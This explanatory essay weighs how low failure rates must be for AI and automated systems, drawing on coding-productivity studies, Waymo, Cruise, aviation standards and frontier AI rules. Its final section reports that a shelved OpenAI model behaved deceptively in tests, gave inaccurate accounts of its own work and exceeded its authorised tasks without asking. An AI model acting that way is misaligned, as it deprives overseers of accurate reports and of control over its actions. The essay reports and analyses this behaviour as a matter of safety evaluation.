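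Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled from its earlier level only after about nine months of use. Karpathy's view would attribute the delay to the wait for better models, but the developers might also have needed practice. The data can't separate the two explanations because several new models came out while everyone was increasing their use of the tools. When He and colleagues tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025, the estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases.

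Gains also varied with the age of the project. In projects started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older projects the estimate was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Agents may fail more often in old code, but the older projects also use older technology, which could also explain the difference.

On the gradual view, people give AI the tasks it can handle and check the results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) offers some support for the first claim, since people merged pull requests by coding agents faster than those by human programmers, possibly because the agents' changes were narrower. The second claim looks less certain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. The programmers may have checked the work themselves,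 which such records don't show.

### From code to finished software

Companies sell finished software, so the number of changes their programmers make is only an early measure of value. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through several generations of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows activity after adopting all the tools, as a multiple of the activity expected without them.

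| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If the previous stage produces $A$ times as much and people put in no extra work, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

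$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

where $\theta$ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage produces 1% more. The exponent follows from their estimate of how easily one input replaces the other. With $\theta = 0.5$, chosen for illustration, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

Failures are one reason for the bottleneck, because people have to review AI work that may be wrong. In the model, a person can review more work when each piece needs less attention. If the work needed no review, AI could take over that stage completely. But even a perfectly reliable AI programmer would have to wait for someone to decide what the software should do and when to publish it. Demirer and colleagues do not separate the time people spend catching mistakes from the time they spend on these decisions.

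Some of the drop may also come from how the stages are counted. If a team that releases a new version every month puts twice as many improvements in each one, its customers are better off, but the number of releases doesn't change.

The app stores give a less ambiguous result. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had appeared since mid-2025 in most of the four large marketplaces they studied, which included Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. More of the new apps failed to find even a small audience, either because they were poor or because people had not discovered them yet. These data can't show that failures kept the value down, because a flawless app that nobody wants would look the same as a faulty one. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the value might be.

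### Profits and interventions

Surveys of companies show a similar gap between activity and results. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of firms with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed roughly flat, at a little under 40%.

Unreliable agents could explain this, since a firm that pays people to check everything may save little. Other possible explanations are the cost of the software, the months it takes to reorganise work, and competition that passes the savings on to customers. The question about profit also records only whether AI had any effect, so a firm whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 10% would count the same in both years.

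In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

This evidence can support both sides. The tasks succeeded, so the agents were producing something useful while they still needed help. But if the need for help arises at a constant rate and half of six-hour tasks need none, only about 1% of 40-hour tasks would need none, and agents would still be far from working alone for a week. A researcher may also intervene when the agent has made no mistake, for example to change the goal or supply a missing file.

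The value of such an agent depends mostly on whether someone has to watch it. If it stops and asks for help, and helping takes 20 minutes, the researcher still saves more than five hours on a six-hour task. If it carries on without detecting its mistake, the researcher has to watch the work throughout and loses most of that saving.

### Driverless taxis and normal X-rays

A taxi company that tests self-driving cars with a safety driver on board pays the same wages whether the car needs help every ten miles or every 10,000. The greater reliability makes the ride smoother, but the company saves no wages until it can remove the driver. By then, failures must be rare enough for the car to run with nobody there to prevent a crash. Waymo achieved its low rate of injury crashes in cars that had no safety driver.

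Remote staff slightly reduce how reliable driverless taxis must be before they earn money. Karpathy suspects that more people are helping these taxis remotely than passengers realise, though he says he doesn't know how Waymo's system works. If a car needed six minutes of help every ten hours, to use invented figures, one person could look after dozens of cars, and more as the cars improved. This works only for problems that can wait, such as a blocked street. A car about to hit a cyclist can't wait for help, so the company must still reach the full required reliability for that kind of failure before it earns anything.

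Some medical tasks are easier to divide between a program and doctors. Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong, and a program could report the ones it is surest are normal and leave the rest to radiologists. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial program of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three specialists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, including 617 they judged critically abnormal.

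| | Program | Original radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays missed | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 299 of 1,078 (27.7%) |
| Critical X-rays missed | 1 of 617 (0.2%) | 39 of 597 (6.5%) |

The program called only 130 of the X-rays (8.5%) normal, and it was right about 120 of them. It achieved its low miss rate by leaving more than 90% of the X-rays to people, including most of the normal ones. It would probably save less than 8.5% of the reading time, because a normal X-ray is usually quick to read.

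The comparison with radiologists makes the program look somewhat better than it is, because a radiologist may leave a minor or already known finding out of a report, whereas the specialists were looking for everything. The study was also retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the program. The program missed 0.9% of the abnormal X-rays, but 10 of the 130 it cleared were abnormal, which matters more to a patient who is told their X-ray is normal. Hospitals with healthier patients would have fewer such errors and could give the program a larger share of the work.

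Even so, a hospital could benefit somewhat from this program at two nines, because each X-ray is a separate job and the program can decline it. As the program improves, the hospital can give it a larger share of the X-rays. A taxi can also decline a trip, and Waymo limits its cars to areas it has mapped, but once the trip has begun, the car has to deal with whatever happens.

### Data that would separate the two views

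Suppose an AI system does a job of 20 steps, each of which would take a person five minutes. In one version, nobody checks the work until the end, and a single mistake ruins the whole job. In the other, a person spends one minute checking each step, catches every mistake and redoes the failed steps by hand.

| Failure rate per step | Jobs without a mistake, no checking | Human time saved, with checking |
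|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 70% |
| 1% | 82% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 80% |

When people check the output, most of the value is there at a 10% failure rate, and cutting that rate to 0.1% adds only ten percentage points. Checking takes the last fifth of the time, which, as with the invoices, is saved only when people can stop checking. So the same job can provide value both while failures are common and after they become rare, and the amount that comes later depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work.

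Companies could measure this by recording, for each new model, how often it fails on a fixed kind of job, how many minutes people spend checking and repairing its work, and how much work gets finished. If output stayed flat through several improvements in reliability and then jumped when people stopped checking, that would support Karpathy's view. Steady gains from one model to the next would count against it. He and colleagues had dates and comments for each review, but not the minutes reviewers spent or the defects customers found later.

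An experiment could show whether failures limit output. A company could let a random half of its low-risk changes skip human review, then trace every outage and bug report over the next year to the change that caused it. If more software shipped and defects did not increase, the review was slowing output without preventing much harm. If defects increased, the AI's failures were the constraint. To test whether the delay comes later, in planning and publishing releases, the company could give some teams more people for that work while every team kept the same model. If those teams released more, a shortage of staff, rather than the model's failure rate, would explain much of the missing value.

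## What failure rate is low enough?

A failure rate of one in a million is far too high for a flight computer and needlessly low for a film recommender. Regulators and developers have three main ways to set the limit. They can fix a number in advance, require a system to do better than people, or forbid certain kinds of failure no matter how well the system performs on average. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another, as Waymo's taxis have.

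### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flight hour began as a rough calculation. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a former association of European regulators, gave the reasoning in its guidance *System Design and Analysis*. Aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aeroplane's systems caused about 10% of those accidents. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for all systems together.

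Nobody could check that total without first analysing every system on the aeroplane. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that about 100 different failure conditions could each prevent a safe flight and landing, and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives a different history. In that account, there were about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. To make flying safer, regulators set the limit for accidents caused by faulty systems at one per ten million hours. In both accounts, the figure came from past accident rates and a round number of failure conditions, not from what passengers would accept.

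The limit still allows some accidents. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. One failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of causing an accident in that time. A hundred such conditions would cause nine accidents on average.

Less severe failures can be more frequent.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
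|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | $10^{-9}$ |

Besides meeting a numerical limit on failure rates, aircraft designers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the aeroplane would survive. Even a long record of service without such a failure "can never be enough" to show that one is extremely improbable.

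Regulators sometimes don't set a numerical failure rate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, exempts certain evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability. Manufacturers instead have to include particular design features or pass specific reliability tests. A chatbot's conversations vary even more than evacuations do, so its probability of failure may be at least as hard to calculate.

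### Safety integrity levels

Outside aviation, the standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. Engineers estimate how often a danger would arise without protection and how often they can tolerate the accident. The ratio determines how reliable the protection has to be. Suppose pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years. The relief system may then fail at most once in 1,000 demands.

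| Level | Failures per demand, if it acts only when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if it runs continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The tank's relief system is on the boundary between levels 2 and 3, as is the reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B.

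Engineers can support such figures for a valve or a relay with records of past failures. This is harder for software, because testing cannot confirm the lowest rates and nobody can know how many errors remain. Both the aviation rules and IEC 61508 therefore require stricter development methods for more critical software. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, objected that nobody had shown that following a prescribed development process reliably affects the quality of the product. By his account, the best teams still left about one defect in every 25,000 lines of code. He recommended that engineers stop claiming ultra-low failure rates.

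Machine learning makes the substitution even harder. Aviation's software methods rely on tracing each part of a program to a requirement, and nobody can do that for the parameters of a neural network. In its 2024 guidance on "learning assurance", the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers for evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the network handles new inputs. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not yet more autonomous ones. The FAA's roadmap of the same year distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. A designer who can't show that a network meets a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ can still use it where its failure would be less than catastrophic, or add a verified backup.

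### Better than people

A regulator that requires driverless cars to be safer than human drivers still has to decide how much safer. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, modelled road deaths under three policies. The most permissive allowed companies to sell driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average American driver. The other two required the cars to be 75% or 90% safer.

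RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Almost perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting did not save more lives in the long term in any scenario that Kalra and Groves tried, and early release saved more lives over the first 15 years in nearly all of them.

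Very little of the benefit comes directly from the first cars. If cars that were 10% safer drove 5% of American miles, they would prevent about 190 of the country's roughly 37,000 annual road deaths. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes later, because the model assumes that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road and that buyers take decades to switch, so a late start delays the whole transition.

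Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt that self-driving cars need mass sales to improve. Its taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, better than the 75% threshold, and Waymo achieved this with only about 3,000 cars. But those cars were already carrying passengers on public roads. A rule that kept every car off the road until it was 75% safer would have made this evidence much harder to collect.

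Kalra warned that one crash could also turn the public against driverless cars and halt the industry. Suppose such a backlash would cut the lives saved by early release from 1.1 million to 300,000 (an invented figure). If waiting would prevent a backlash, it would save more lives on average than early release whenever the risk of a backlash after early release was above 65%. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse ran a driverless vehicle company, and said this had not influenced the work.

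### Why people may demand more of machines

Surveys suggest that the public wants self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people which traffic risks they would accept from each. Respondents tolerated self-driving cars as readily as human drivers only if the cars were four to five times as safe. Half hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% fewer accidents, which is close to the 75% policy that leads to more deaths in Kalra and Groves's model.

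One reason to want a margin is that most drivers are safer than average, because a few dangerous drivers raise the average death rate. Suppose that 10% of driving, by people who are drunk, exhausted or reckless, causes half of all deaths. The death rate for the other 90% is then 56% of the average. A car 10% safer than average would be 62% more dangerous than those careful drivers, so they would be right to refuse it.

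Every copy of a program also has the same faults. A reckless driver endangers the people nearby, but a bad update can reach thousands of cars overnight. The company earns fares by taking a risk that pedestrians did not choose. A demanding standard gives the company a reason to keep improving.

But the careful driver's objection doesn't justify keeping the car from everyone. In the same example, the dangerous 10% of drivers have five times the average death rate, so the car would cut their risk by 82%. Letting people choose would save lives if enough of those drivers switched. A strict standard would let those deaths continue, and the delay would attract little blame because nobody could identify the people an earlier release would have saved, whereas people killed by driverless cars can be identified and usually appear in the news.

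The two arguments are partly about different decisions. A careful driver can reasonably wait for a much safer car, while a regulator has to count both the deaths the cars would cause and the deaths they would prevent. The risk of a shared fault still matters to the regulator, who can reduce it by requiring companies to release updates gradually.

### Failures that an average can hide

Crash rates do not show whether a car obeys the law or takes risks with children. The car industry defines safety more broadly as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to deploy new software or enter a new city.

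One criterion compares the predicted crash rate, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. Another tests the software in conflicts that other road users start, and compares it with Waymo's model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road, a higher standard than the average driver. Other criteria cover traffic law, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, stops that block traffic, and cybersecurity. Waymo also tracks how often its testers still discover new scenarios that could cause severe injuries, as an indication of how many they have missed.

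Waymo weighs the criteria together, and none automatically outranks the others. But Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked an entire deployment. Waymo can also approve software with conditions, such as a limit on total miles or a gradual release. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical limits, arguing that the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo's own staff propose and approve the targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

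Waymo applied this kind of judgement to its school bus failures. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, some cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

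KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted 19 school bus violations, including one in which a student was still crossing the road. No car hit anyone. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. In December its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided to issue a recall.

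Waymo and the school district still disagreed about the remaining risk. Waymo's chief safety officer said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the district wanted them off the road while children travelled to and from school. Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo rejected the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating".

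The human benchmark can conflict with a rule against certain failures, as it did in a January 2026 case described in a preliminary report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car behaved no worse than those drivers, but all six vehicles passed the bus illegally.

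In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The company had also issued a recall in May because its cars could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

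### One crash that closed a company's service

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, lost its permits after a single crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, calling the cars unsafe for public operation and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the taxi business in December 2024.

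Cruise had driven about five million miles without a human driver. Human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash over that distance, at the rate Waymo uses for its own cities, so one such crash is weak evidence of whether Cruise was more dangerous than they are. But almost any driver who had just hit someone would check where the person was before moving the car, and a car that fails to do so has a fault that could recur. The accusation that Cruise misled regulators was a separate reason to act, since regulators can't rely on a company's failure rates if they can't trust its reports.

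### Waymo by aviation's standard

Waymo's record can also be compared with aviation's target of one serious accident per ten million hours ($10^{-7}$ per hour) from all systems together. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 271.3 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, the speed that RAND assumed for its test fleet, those miles take 10.9 million hours, which gives a rate of about $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour.

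| | Serious crashes per 10 million hours |
|---|---|
| Human drivers, on Waymo's benchmark | 53 |
| Waymo | 2.8 (95% interval: 0.6 to 8.1) |
| Aviation's target for all systems together | 1 |

Waymo's rate is well below the human benchmark but appears to be above the aviation target, though three crashes are too few to be sure. The aviation comparison also puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its figure includes crashes that other drivers caused, while aviation's covers only faults in the aeroplane. A regulator who insisted on the aviation target could keep the cars off the road and leave their passengers with human drivers, whose rate is 19 times as high as Waymo's.

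The school bus failures would hardly affect either comparison, since no one was hurt. They matter under the third standard because a car that keeps driving while children are crossing may eventually hit one, and the crash rate would not reflect that danger until it did.

### Limits for frontier AI

Rules for the most advanced AI models tend to specify how severe an outcome must be, but describe its acceptable probability only in words. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition gives no probability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework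 of 2025 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and leaves the limit to judgement.

Someone could copy aviation's arithmetic. Suppose society tolerated one such catastrophe a century and divided that allowance equally among ten developers and ten kinds of failure. Each developer could then have a $10^{-4}$ chance per year of causing a catastrophe through each kind of failure, or about $3 \times 10^{-16}$ per query for a service that answered a billion queries a day. Aviation regulators could start from a known accident rate, but the tolerable rate here is invented, and nobody could measure whether a model met it.

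In practice, a developer can compare a new model with the last one. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects, but her reported remarks don't define the bar numerically.

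Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, and that Jain found it difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model completes five more tasks in every 100 than the old one, and exceeds its authority in one more task in every 1,000. The new model is still better on average unless one overstep does more harm than 50 completed tasks do good. That could easily be true if the model breaks into another company's server, but not if it reformats a file nobody asked it to touch.

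OpenAI's decision is closer to the third standard because it held back a more capable model over certain kinds of behaviour. The three standards would be easier to compare if OpenAI published how often each model exceeded its authority, how serious the cases were, and what rate it would accept. Users could then decide whether that limit suited their work. A company that lets an agent edit drafts can tolerate far more oversteps than one that gives it access to a payment system.
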